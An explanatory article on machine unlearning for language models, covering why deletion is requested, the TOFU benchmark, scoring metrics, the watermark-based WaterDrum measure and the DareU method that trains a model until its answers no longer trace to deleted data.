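# Unlearning by de-attribution in language models: what it removes and what it leaves behind

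## What it means for a language model to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developers had never used some of the training data. This is hard to do with a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts the model's billions of parameters a little at a time, and each document affects a great many of them, so nobody can find the parameters that hold one person's birthday and delete them. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) introduced a recent approach, de-attribution, in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*. Their method, DareU, trains a model further until a tracing tool no longer links its answers to the data that someone wants deleted. Researchers disagree about what counts as forgetting, and therefore about whether such a model has forgotten anything.

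### Why people ask for deletion

Much of the pressure to make language models forget comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people ask companies to erase their personal data, which language models sometimes memorise and reproduce. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI EUR 15 million in 2024, but the decision was overturned after a court challenge, as Xu, Du and colleagues recount in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026). Copyright is another source of requests, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Other data turns out to be false, and *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scientific papers retracted for fabricated results.

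The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that developers cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a developer has used personal data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset and even the model. When deciding whether such a drastic order is proportionate, the regulator may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

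### Why developers rarely retrain

The clean solution is to train a new model without the offending data, but this is expensive. Lu, Pan and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at more than $100 million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. In the institute's newsletter, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of its released models, only a tenth of its spending on research computing. A developer who retrains need not repeat the experiments that led up to the final run. But deletion requests arrive one after another, and a developer who retrained for each would pay for the final run every time.

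Unlearning can be much faster than retraining, even in a small laboratory setting. Lu, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters (fine-tuning means training a model further on a small specialised dataset). Repeating the fine-tuning without the unwanted data took 1,224 seconds, while the fastest unlearning method they tried took 31 seconds.

### The retrained model as the reference

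The forget set is the training data the developer has to remove, and the retain set is the training data whose effect should stay. The retrained model is a model trained again on the retain set alone. The data owner is the person or organization whose dataset was used in training and who may ask for its removal.

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. The formal definition therefore compares probability distributions rather than single models. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) call unlearning exact if the models it may produce follow the same distribution as the models that retraining on the retain set may produce, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a threshold that the researcher states in advance. A common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical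 theory of how much a computation reveals about its inputs. For every set S of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in S must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped.

In practice nobody checks large language models this way. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of the model, which is infeasible at this scale. Researchers instead compare the unlearned model with one or a few retrained models on a limited set of questions.

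Under this definition, a properly unlearned model should still produce a fact from the forget set if that fact also appears in the retain set or follows from something there, because the retrained model will produce it too. A model can also stop reproducing the forget set while still being influenced by it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on someone's worked mathematical solutions. After "unlearning", it no longer answers the exact questions in that dataset, but it still solves hard problems of the same sort. If the retrained model could not solve them, the data still influences the model. Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retrained model, and use a different name for teaching a model to refuse a topic.

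### TOFU, the standard test

To compare unlearning methods, researchers need to know exactly where a model learned a fact, and with text from the web they almost never do. Maini and colleagues solved this with the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), a dataset of 4,000 question-answer pairs written by GPT-4, with 20 pairs for each of 200 made-up authors. When they first tried a generic prompt, GPT-4 produced authors born mostly in the 1970s, whose book titles had words like "echoes" and "whispers". For the final version, they specified details such as each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, and GPT-4 filled in the rest.

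In TOFU, the experimenter fine-tunes a model on 200 invented authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 per cent). Three other sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, check for collateral damage. Producing the retrained model takes little compute, because it only means repeating the fine-tuning without the chosen authors. TOFU has become the de facto standard test for unlearning in language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025).

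TOFU simplifies the problem by supplying the forget set, whereas a developer facing a real request would first have to find every document that mentions the person. Maini and colleagues also test only the removal of everything about a person, never of a single fact. And fine-tuning on a few thousand short answers may leave shallower traces than training on years of web text about a real person, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method would work on real people.

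### Gradient ascent and its successors

Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. Gradient ascent is meant to undo that training by adjusting the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set, so that the model becomes less likely to produce those texts. But the loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness soon drops to zero, which they call catastrophic collapse. Adding a term that protects the retain set helps, though not always enough. After two passes of one such variant, Maini and colleagues asked a model about an invented author's next career step and got a reply that ended in "running running running".

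Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO), which shrinks the gradient-ascent step for an example as the model unlearns it. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. In the simplest setting, NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent step by 2r/(1 + r). This factor starts at 1, which gives the same step as plain gradient ascent. It falls to about 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less likely and to about 0.02 at a hundred times less likely, so examples the model has already unlearned have almost no further effect on it. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues used NPO to forget half of the data with reasonable results, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth. NPO still aims to make certain texts improbable, however, and DareU objects that gibberish is improbable too.

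"I don't know" training avoids gibberish by teaching the model a replacement answer. Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of 100 refusals, such as "I do not know the answer", and trained on these together with the correct answers from the retain set. But a model that had never been trained on text about the invented author would usually guess instead of refusing, and a refusal can also reveal to an outsider whose data the developer was asked to remove.

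### Scoring an answer: ROUGE-L recall and membership inference

The usual score for forgetting is ROUGE-L recall, which ranges from 0 to 1. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and a reference text, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. One of the TOFU reference answers has ten words: "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". If a model gives the same sentence but ends it with "Romance", it matches eight words and scores 0.8, although the answer is wrong. "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" is correct but scores only 0.5, counting the possessive as a match. "I do not know the answer" scores 0.1 because it matches the word "the".

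A low score does not show that a model has lost a fact, and the right score is not zero. In the TOFU experiments of Lu, Pan and colleagues, Llama-2-7B scored 0.91 on the forget set before unlearning. A model retrained without that set scored 0.38, presumably because it copies the wording of the question and guesses the rest. A model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.03. If lower scores were better, that model would rank far above the retrained one, which by definition has forgotten perfectly.

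Maini and colleagues tried to get around the wording problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to different answers. Their truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. They then tested whether the ratios from the unlearned and retrained models could come from the same distribution. When only two authors had to be forgotten, all four of their methods failed the test. With larger forget sets, some models passed or came close, but by then they were useless for other tasks.

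Membership inference is a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. If the model finds the words of one biography much more predictable than those of another in the same style, the tester guesses that the predictable one was in the training data. The test's score is how often it ranks a training text above an outside text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lu, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers and marked 400 of them as the forget set. The test scored 0.91 on the original model and 0.58 on the retrained one, as one would hope. On TOFU it scored above 0.99 even on the retrained model, which had never been trained on the forgotten authors. This is probably because the outside texts differ in kind from the forget set, and the test was picking up that difference. Membership inference scores, like ROUGE-L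 scores, mean little without a retrained model to compare against.

### Suppression and erasure

All of these scores depend on what the model outputs or the probabilities it assigns, but a model can encode a fact without outputting it. Suppression keeps a model from outputting information it still encodes, while erasure removes that information. Much of what companies offer today is suppression. OpenAI, for example, lets people ask it to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. A reputation manager who handles such requests reports in *When a Client Asks You to Correct What AI Says About Them*, written for the Society for Computers & Law, that the same false claim can come back under a slightly different prompt. Some lawyers think suppression is as much as the law can expect for now. The Delhi High Court ruled in May 2026 that the right to be forgotten is part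 of the fundamental right to privacy. The experts Mishra interviewed for *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (2026) mostly wanted to focus on preventing disclosure, since they doubted that a trained model could be made to forget completely.

Good suppression may be enough if the only concern is what a chatbot tells strangers, but not if others can download the model and alter it, or if the complaint is that the developer still profits from the data. Two kinds of test examine more than the model's answers. A probe is a small model trained to read information from another model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that model computes at each layer before it produces a word), and it tests whether the forgotten fact is still there. Relearning means training the unlearned model further to test how quickly the forgotten content returns.

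### Data attribution

Data attribution estimates how much a given owner's data shaped a given answer. It produces an attribution score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the answer is traced more strongly to that owner. One advantage of this score as a measure of forgetting is that its target for a deleted owner is always close to zero, whereas the target ROUGE-L score varies by question and can only be found from the retrained model. But a low attribution score describes only the answer, so it cannot by itself distinguish erasure from suppression.

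"Attribution" is easily confused with "attribute", which here means one named fact about a person or thing. For example, one of Carmen Montenegro's attributes is that she writes historical fiction. Attribution would be tracing a model's answer about her genre back to whoever supplied her biography.

The standard ways of computing attribution require a lot of computation. Leave-one-out retraining trains the model again without one owner's data and measures how much the answer changes. Shapley values average the effect of adding an owner's data over every combination of the other owners, and with 20 owners there are more than a million combinations of datasets to consider. Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from training gradients without retraining, but tracing many answers still takes a lot of computation. An unlearning method that has to score thousands of answers needs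 a faster way to attribute them, such as a hidden watermark in each owner's text or a small classifier that predicts the owner from the answer.

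## WaterDrum: measuring forgetting by tracing answers to their source

Researchers used the hidden watermark before the classifier, at first only to measure forgetting. Lu, Niu and colleagues posted WaterDrum, short for "watermark-based data-centric unlearning metric", in May 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They wanted a score that a developer could interpret without a retrained model. If each owner's text carries a signal that occurs nowhere else, a model that never trained on that text cannot pick up the signal, even if other owners wrote about the same subject.

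### How Waterfall marks a text

Each data owner chooses a secret key. A watermarking program uses the key to reword the owner's text while keeping its meaning. The developer trains the model on the reworded text and never needs the key. Later, the owner asks the model questions and runs a verification program on the answers. The program gives a high score if the wording carries that key's signal and a score near zero if it does not.

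WaterDrum takes both programs from an existing system, Waterfall. *Waterfall* (Lau, Niu and colleagues, 2024) has a language model reword the text, so that "The cat caught the rat" might become "The rat was captured by the cat". A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the likelier the model is to choose that token. Waterfall shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the key and the last few tokens, then adds a fixed wave to the scores, raising them at some places in the shuffled order and lowering them at others. It then restores the normal order and lets the model choose. Because the shuffled order changes at every step, the wave doesn't favour any particular word across the whole text.

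Lau and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vocabulary of three tokens, which the model scores 3, 2 and 1. Without a watermark, the model picks them with probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Suppose the watermark shuffles the tokens, then adds 1 to the score of the token in first place and subtracts 1 from the score of the token in third. If the shuffle puts the weakest token first and the middle one last, those two swap probabilities. At the next step the order changes and a different token gains. Averaged over all six possible orders, the chosen token is in first place 58.5 per cent of the time and in third place only 12.6 per cent, whereas in unmarked text it is in each place a third of the time. The verifier uses the key to rebuild the orders, counts how often the chosen tokens were in each place and weights the counts by the signal, which gives 0.585 − 0.126, or about 0.46.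 For unmarked text, or with the wrong key, the result is about 0. The verifier needs no language model and can check 1,000 answers in about three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The signal is spread over many short runs of tokens, so it remains detectable after a fair amount of editing. Lau and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. On news articles, AUROC was 0.992 before editing, 0.951 after translation into Spanish and back, and 0.881 after paraphrasing by a language model.

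For unlearning, the watermark must also carry over from the training text into the model's answers. Language models rarely write short word sequences that are absent from their training text, so a model trained on watermarked text tends to reproduce watermarked sequences. To test this, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 XL on abstracts of scientific papers from arXiv. They prompted it with the first 50 tokens of an abstract and checked the next 100 tokens it wrote for the watermark. After about 100 queries, the verifier reached an AUROC of 1.0, even when the training data contained watermarks from 100 owners.

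### WASA's invisible characters

An earlier system, WASA, hides a code between the words of a text without changing the wording. In *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) built each code from ten characters, each one of six Unicode characters that take up no visible space, which allows about 60 million codes. The platform operator inserts each owner's code into the 20 per cent of that owner's sentences with the most distinctive vocabulary, and trains the model to write the codes along with the words. A Llama-2 model produced the right owner's code 77 per cent of the time with ten owners and 63 per cent of the time with 50.

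Anyone can strip invisible characters out of an answer, so Wang and colleagues feed the cleaned text back into the model, which writes the code again. With GPT-2 and ten owners, the rewritten code was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the original codes. This works only because the model has learned which subjects and styles go with which code, so WASA behaves rather like a classifier that outputs its labels as invisible characters. WASA also assumes that the developer is honest. A developer who wanted to hide the use of someone's data could find the characters in the training text and delete them, whereas Waterfall's signal cannot be detected without the key.

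### Four requirements for a measure of forgetting

Lu and colleagues also set out four requirements for any measure of forgetting, whether or not it uses watermarks: separability, calibration, feasibility and robustness to similar data. Let M(answer, owner) be the measure's score for how much an owner's data shows in an answer. Let R be the retrained model and R(q) its answer to a query q.

Separability means that the score can tell data that influences a model from data that does not. Take a query q built from the text of an owner a, whose data stayed in the training set, and a query p built from the text of an owner b, whose data the developer left out. Then

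P[ M(R(q), a) > M(R(p), b) ] ≈ 1

The probability on the left is again an AUROC. If it is close to 1, some threshold separates the two groups of answers.

Calibration means that the score is proportional to the amount of data left. Suppose the forget set has n texts, and a developer retrains the model on the retain set plus k texts drawn at random from the forget set. Let A(k) be the average score of that model's answers to queries about the whole forget set. Then, averaged over the random draws,

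A(k) ∝ k / n

It follows that A(0) = 0, so perfect forgetting always scores zero. The developer still has the original model, and its score sets the other end of the scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that a developer and a data owner could use such a score to negotiate how much forgetting is enough and how much to compensate the owner for whatever is not forgotten.

Feasibility rules out any score that can be interpreted only by comparison with a retrained model. It also rules out scores that need the model's parameters or probabilities, since a data owner usually sees only the model's answers. Robustness to similar data means that separability and calibration still hold when the retain set resembles the forget set. Lu and colleagues give the example of two reports of the same football match, one from Reuters and one from *The Straits Times*. If only Reuters withdraws its article, a model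 retrained without it can still describe the match, so a score based on overlapping words may wrongly suggest that the Reuters article is still in use.

### The abstracts and the results

TOFU's forget and retain sets have little in common, so Lu and colleagues built a dataset in which they could control the overlap between the two. It has 8,000 arXiv abstracts, 400 from each of 20 subject categories, and each category represents one data owner. The abstracts average 260 tokens, against 59 for a TOFU item. All of them appeared after the release of Llama-2, so they cannot have been in its original training data. Lu and colleagues watermarked both datasets and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. In some runs they also added exact copies or GPT-4 paraphrases of the forget set to the retain set under another owner's name. Lu, Pan and colleagues later used the abstracts to test DareU.

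The table gives the separability results for models retrained without the forget set.

| Dataset and copies in the retain set | ROUGE-L recall | WaterDrum |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, exact copies | 0.510 | 0.926 |
| TOFU, paraphrased copies | 0.798 | 0.954 |
| TOFU, no copies | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Abstracts, exact copies | 0.334 | 0.957 |
| Abstracts, paraphrased copies | 0.960 | 0.963 |
| Abstracts, no copies | 0.974 | 0.965 |

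WaterDrum's AUROC stays above 0.92 throughout, while ROUGE-L's falls to chance or below when the retain set holds exact copies. Without copies, ROUGE-L does about as well as WaterDrum, and slightly better on the abstracts. The comparison also favors WaterDrum because its model trained on watermarked text, in which each owner's key had reworded the copies differently, so they were no longer identical. The ROUGE-L model trained on the plain text, where the copies were identical. When Lu and colleagues computed ROUGE-L on models trained on the watermarked text, its AUROC with exact copies rose to 0.926 on TOFU, the same as WaterDrum's, and to 0.979 on the abstracts, higher than WaterDrum's. Much of the gain in separability therefore comes from rewording the data, and a developer could get it without the verifier.

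The verifier's main strength is calibration, meaning that its score rises roughly in proportion to how much of the forget set the model was trained on. Lu and colleagues retrained the model with none of the forget set, then with a tenth, two tenths and so on, and fitted a straight line through zero to the scores. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if the scores lie exactly on the line and negative if a flat line would fit better. WaterDrum's R² was between 0.963 and 0.991 on the abstracts and between 0.889 and 0.947 on TOFU. For ROUGE-L on the abstracts, it was 0.650 without copies and −37 with exact copies.

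ROUGE-L does badly here because even a model that has forgotten perfectly scores well above zero. When Lu and colleagues subtracted the retrained model's score from each result, the R² for ROUGE-L on the abstracts rose to 0.998 without copies and 0.923 with exact copies. ROUGE-L can therefore track forgetting quite well, but only if the developer has already retrained the model.

Every model in the calibration test was retrained without part of the forget set. Unlearning methods change a model in other ways, for instance by making it avoid a topic, and the test does not show that a score of 0.3 after unlearning means that 30% of the forget set still has influence. This matters for the proposed negotiations over compensation, where both sides would read the score as that proportion.

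WaterDrum also depends heavily on Waterfall. Developers usually add text watermarks to a model's output so that people can later tell that the model wrote it. Lu and colleagues adapted three of these watermarks to mark training data instead. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, had an AUROC of 0.549 on the abstracts, barely above chance. KGW had a high R² of 0.996 but an AUROC of only 0.871, probably because it wasn't designed to keep several owners' signals apart.

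### How existing unlearning methods scored

Lu and colleagues then scored four unlearning methods on the abstracts by measuring how much of the forget set's signal and how much of the retain set's signal remained. A perfect method would bring the first close to zero and leave the second unchanged.

Two of the methods, KL minimisation and the task-vector method, removed all of the forget set's signal and most of the retain set's. KL minimisation combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting away from the original model on the retain set. The task-vector method trains the model further on the forget set, records how its parameters change, and moves the original parameters in the opposite direction. The remaining two methods kept part of the retain set's signal but left much of the forget set's. One trains the model again on the retain set and relies on the forget set's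 influence to fade. The other, SCRUB, alternates between pushing the model away from its original answers on the forget set and pulling it back towards them on the retain set. Both go through the retain set again, and since fine-tuning usually takes only a few passes over the data, they can take almost as much compute as retraining.

None of the four came near the retrained model, and the pattern was the same when three or five owners asked for deletion at once. The comparison omits NPO and gradient ascent, which Lu and colleagues excluded because it was already known to produce gibberish. The comparison still shows why the forget-set score is not enough by itself, since gibberish carries no watermark and a ruined model would get a perfect score for forgetting.

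### What the owners and the developer must agree to

The most serious practical limit is that owners have to watermark their data before training, so WaterDrum cannot test whether today's models have forgotten text that they learned without a watermark. Lu and colleagues reply that owners can insist on watermarked versions in future training, and that recent text may matter more to future models. This is plausible for a news agency, but it gives little help to the typical claimant under privacy law, a private person whose birth date appears on a web page that somebody else wrote.

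Watermarking is fast, taking about ten seconds per 1,000 TOFU items on a graphics processor. But a language model has to rewrite every text, and Lu and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the rewritten versions are factually correct, so a publisher would have to check them. Lau and colleagues add that the method is poorly suited to poems and other works whose value lies in their wording.

WaterDrum also suits only requests to remove a particular owner's data. A developer who wants a model to lose dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, wants it gone no matter how many owners supplied it. Lu and colleagues accept that direct questions are a better test in that case.

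The owners must keep their keys secret, since a developer with the key could compute the score and look for ways to lower it. The experiments used the numbers 0 to 19 as keys, which would not be secure in practice. Even without the key, a developer could cheat by leaving the model unchanged and intercepting suspicious questions. Lu and colleagues simulated this with a filter that replaced any answer too similar to the forget set. To bring the score down from 1 to 0.2, the filter had to replace about 70 per cent of the answers, which would noticeably damage the product. But this test used questions based on other abstracts in the same field, so that the developer could not easily recognise them. In WaterDrum's standard procedure, owners prompt the model with the openings of their own texts. A developer who kept a copy of the forget set could spot those prompts at once, so a suspicious owner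 should ask about related material instead.

Because the key is secret, a data owner could also report a falsely high score. Lu and colleagues therefore want a trusted third party to receive the key and access to the model, and to certify the score on a list of questions that both sides have approved.

### Training against the score

The fixed list of questions also guards against a developer who repeatedly requests the score and adjusts the model until the score falls. Lu and colleagues warn that such adjustments could remove the watermark without any real unlearning. Yet they also propose that future unlearning methods optimise for WaterDrum, which means training a model to lower the score.

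That is risky because Waterfall's signal lies in how a text is phrased. A model could learn to state the same facts in other words, and its score would fall towards zero while it still revealed everything in the forget set. Ordinary paraphrasing does not remove the signal very well, as Lau and colleagues' 0.881 shows, but training directly against the verifier would push the model much harder to remove it. Lu and colleagues did not test a model trained this way. In their calibration experiments, the score followed the amount of data because only the data changed, and there is no reason to expect the same when a model is trained to lower the score.

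DareU trains a model to lower an attribution score, which in one version comes from WASA's watermarks. Lu, Pan and colleagues caution that a low score may not mean the data is gone, and advise users to verify the deletion by another method.

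## DareU: training a model until its answers no longer point to the deleted data

DareU, short for "data attribution-based reinforcement learning for unlearning", comes from the National University of Singapore. Several of its inventors had already worked on WaterDrum. Lu, Pan and colleagues presented DareU at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, and in a plain-language summary they describe it as "forcing the model to make its answers untraceable" to the data to be deleted. DareU trains the model on the answers it writes when asked about the text an owner wants deleted, whereas most earlier methods train the model until the text itself becomes improbable.

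### Two complaints about raising the loss

Lu, Pan and colleagues object first that raising the loss rewards gibberish. Their example comes from TOFU, where a question asks which book by the invented author Edward Patrick Sullivan most clearly shows that he is the son of a radiologist. They scored three answers by how strongly a small classifier traced them to the owner of Sullivan's biography and by how likely the original model was to write them.

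| Answer | Attribution score | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Original model: the correct book, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle* | 0.9998 | −0.0074 |
| Retrained model: an invented book, *The X-Ray of Shadows* | 0.0061 | −0.9984 |
| Collapsed model: "keen keen keen" and so on | 0.2824 | −1.5005 |

The log-likelihoods are presumably averages over the tokens of each answer. If so, the original model gave a typical token a probability of about 99 per cent in its own answer, about 37 per cent in the retrained model's answer, and about 22 per cent in "keen keen keen". Minimising likelihood would favour "keen keen keen", whereas minimising the attribution score would favour the retrained model's answer, which is fluent, wrong, and what one would expect from a model that had never trained on Sullivan's biography.

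This is only one example, though, and the averages suggest the opposite. After gradient ascent, the model answered every forget-set question with gibberish, and its average attribution score was 0.013. The NPO model produced gibberish 24 per cent of the time and scored 0.164. DareU's own model scored 0.324. The classifier gave its lowest average to the model that produced the most gibberish, so minimising the attribution score would not by itself keep a model from producing it. Some other part of DareU has to do that, and Lu, Pan and colleagues suggest it may be the distillation term, which keeps the model close to its old behaviour on the retain set.

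Their second objection is that the right loss after deletion differs between examples, because a retrained model still gets some answers right. It might answer a yes-or-no question about Sullivan correctly half the time by guessing, but almost never guess the title of his book. Lu, Pan and colleagues measured how likely a retrained Llama-2-7B was to give the correct forget-set answers, and the probabilities varied widely. Pushing them all as low as possible therefore takes some below the retrained model's level.

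Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, had already called this the "missing targets" problem. They ran SCRUB on an image classifier and followed individual images from the forget set. Different images matched the retrained models at different times, and many then diverged from them again, so no single stopping time suited them all. To supply the missing targets, they trained many models on random subsets of the data, estimated from these how each training example affects each output, and predicted what a retrained model would output for a given image. They then fine-tuned the original model to match the predictions.

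Georgiev and colleagues define data attribution as predicting how a model's output would change if some of its training data were absent, a much stronger notion than DareU's. It also takes a lot of computation. They trained between 1,000 and 40,000 small models for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. A faster approximation cut the computation about a thousandfold and still worked, though less well.

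### One target for every example

DareU gets around the missing targets by measuring something else. Its objective is to

minimise over θ:  Σ_{i ∈ F} E_{d ∼ D_i} [ DA(i, y_d) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and F for the owners who want their data deleted. For each item d in owner i's dataset D_i, the developer turns the item into a question or an opening to continue, and the model writes an answer y_d. DA(i, y_d) is the attribution score that links this answer to owner i. The objective averages the scores for each owner and adds the averages up.

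An ideal attribution function would score all these answers at about 0 after perfect forgetting, so the developer no longer needs a separate target for each example.

DareU uses a classifier in place of an ideal attribution function, so the problem of when to stop training returns. Lu, Pan and colleagues normally train for one pass through the data, which leaves ROUGE-L recall on the TOFU forget set at 0.407, close to the retrained model's 0.381. Recall falls to 0.323 after a second pass and 0.274 after a third. They explain that an imperfect classifier can misjudge answers the model has already unlearned, so further training risks removing too much. A developer without a retrained model for comparison could not tell that one pass was about right.

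### The classifier

The substitute is a small language model that learns to predict whose data a text came from. Lu, Pan and colleagues used the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to unlearn from Llama-2-7B, and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to unlearn from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. They added a final layer that outputs one probability per owner and trained the classifier on the whole dataset, including the forget set, with the owner's identity as the label. The probability for owner i is the attribution score DA(i, y). They then froze the trained classifier while the larger model learned to lower the attribution score.

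The attribution method picked the right owner for 88 per cent of the original model's answers, counting the owner of the text behind each question as the right one. Nobody can say for certain which data shaped an answer, but the original model reproduces its training answers so closely that this is a reasonable assumption. A classifier built on sentence embeddings did equally well, and attribution using WASA's watermarks was right 79 per cent of the time.

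The classifier measures resemblance. Its only input is the answer, so two models that write the same sentence get the same score, even if one learned the fact from the forget set and the other learned it elsewhere. As with Waterfall's signal, the classifier might miss a deleted fact if the model states it in unfamiliar words.

The classifier also trained only on genuine texts from the owners, so its output for any other kind of text is more or less arbitrary. Lu, Pan and colleagues trained one model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know", and its answers scored 0.394 on average, higher than DareU's, although that answer contains nothing from the forget set. They don't report an average for the retrained model, which would show how low a perfect result scores with this classifier.

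To build the classifier, a developer needs all the training data, sorted by owner. This is more practical for a hospital software company that fine-tuned a model on its clients' files than for a laboratory that trained on the web. The classifier is also trained on the forget set, so the developer would have to delete it after unlearning. Lu, Pan and colleagues point out that nobody needs it after that. They advise developers to protect it until it is deleted, since an outsider could use it for membership inference.

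### Proximal policy optimization

Ordinary training cannot lower this score directly. It adjusts parameters by tracing an error back through every calculation that produced it, which it cannot do through the step where the model picks one token and discards the rest. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The model writes an answer, a separate program gives it a reward, and training makes tokens more likely if they led to a better reward than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one.

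DareU uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO first works out what followed from each token. The return at token t adds up the rewards from that token to the end of the answer, with later rewards counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A learned value function V predicts the return from the text so far. The advantage, A_t = R_t − V_t, is positive when the return is higher than predicted. DareU depends on this comparison because all of its rewards are zero or negative, so the best answer is the one whose return is closest to zero.

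PPO then compares the current model with an old copy, the one that wrote the answers. Let s_t be the probability that the current model gives to token t, divided by the probability that the old copy gave it. PPO maximises the average of

min( s_t A_t , clip(s_t, 0.8, 1.2) A_t )

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

Suppose a token has an advantage of −0.4. At first the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the expression equals −0.4. Lowering the token's probability until the ratio is 0.8 raises the expression to −0.32. Below 0.8 the clipped term keeps it at −0.32, so lowering the probability further doesn't improve it. If an update instead raises the ratio to 1.5, the expression falls to −0.6, because the clip limits only improvement.

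PPO needs this brake because it uses each batch of answers for many updates (20 in DareU's TOFU runs), while the advantages were calculated for the model that wrote the answers and apply less as the current model moves away from it. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring an untrained controller 0 and the best result 1. With the limits at 0.8 and 1.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without any brake, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the controller far worse than at the start.

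Lu, Pan and colleagues considered simpler methods. Preference optimization needs no reward, but it usually needs examples of good and bad answers. When the task is to continue a scientific abstract, nobody can say what the model would have written had it never trained on the original. The researchers also rejected GRPO, a newer variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same question, because generating so many answers takes more computation.

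### From score to reward

PPO needs a reward for every token. DareU takes an attribution score b and computes

χ(b) = ln(1 − b) / 1.05, clipped to between −1 and 0.

An answer with a score of 0 gets a reward of 0, the best possible. The penalty is mild for low scores and then steepens. A score of 0.1 gives −0.10, and 0.5 gives −0.66. The reward reaches −1 at a score of about 0.65 and stays there for higher scores. Of the three answers about Sullivan's book, the correct title would get −1, the invented one −0.006 and "keen keen keen" −0.32.

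Running the classifier after every token would take too long, so DareU cuts the answer into slices and scores the text up to the end of each one. Suppose an answer has three equal slices, and the classifier returns 0.9 after the first, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The transformed scores are −1, −0.66 and −0.10. DareU then replaces them with a running mean over the tokens so far, which is −1, −0.83 and −0.59 at the ends of the three slices. The mean smooths out jumps between slices, and an opening that points to the deleted data lowers the score of everything after it.

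The running mean also penalizes late disclosures less. If the same three scores come in the opposite order, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the running means are −0.10, −0.38 and −0.59, so the slice that reveals the owner gets −0.59 instead of −1. TOFU answers often repeat the question before stating the fact, so the most sensitive words may well fall where the penalty is most diluted.

Slicing still works much better than giving each answer a single reward, which lowered ROUGE-L recall on the TOFU forget set only to 0.631. A separate reward for every token lowered it to 0.427. The standard 15 slices lowered it to 0.407, with far fewer classifier calls than per-token rewards.

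Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, argue for a still narrower target. In an answer stating that Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*, only the title contains the knowledge to be removed, and the rest is ordinary English that the model should keep. They compared models before and after unlearning and found that the change in predictions was concentrated on such knowledge-bearing tokens, so their method penalizes those tokens. DareU gives every token in a slice nearly the same penalty, so it penalizes the words "first published novel is" along with the title.

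In principle, the reward also has the side effect of pushing the model towards shorter answers, regardless of what it remembers. No reward is above zero, and the return adds up the rewards of all later tokens, so an answer that stops early accumulates a smaller penalty than one that continues.

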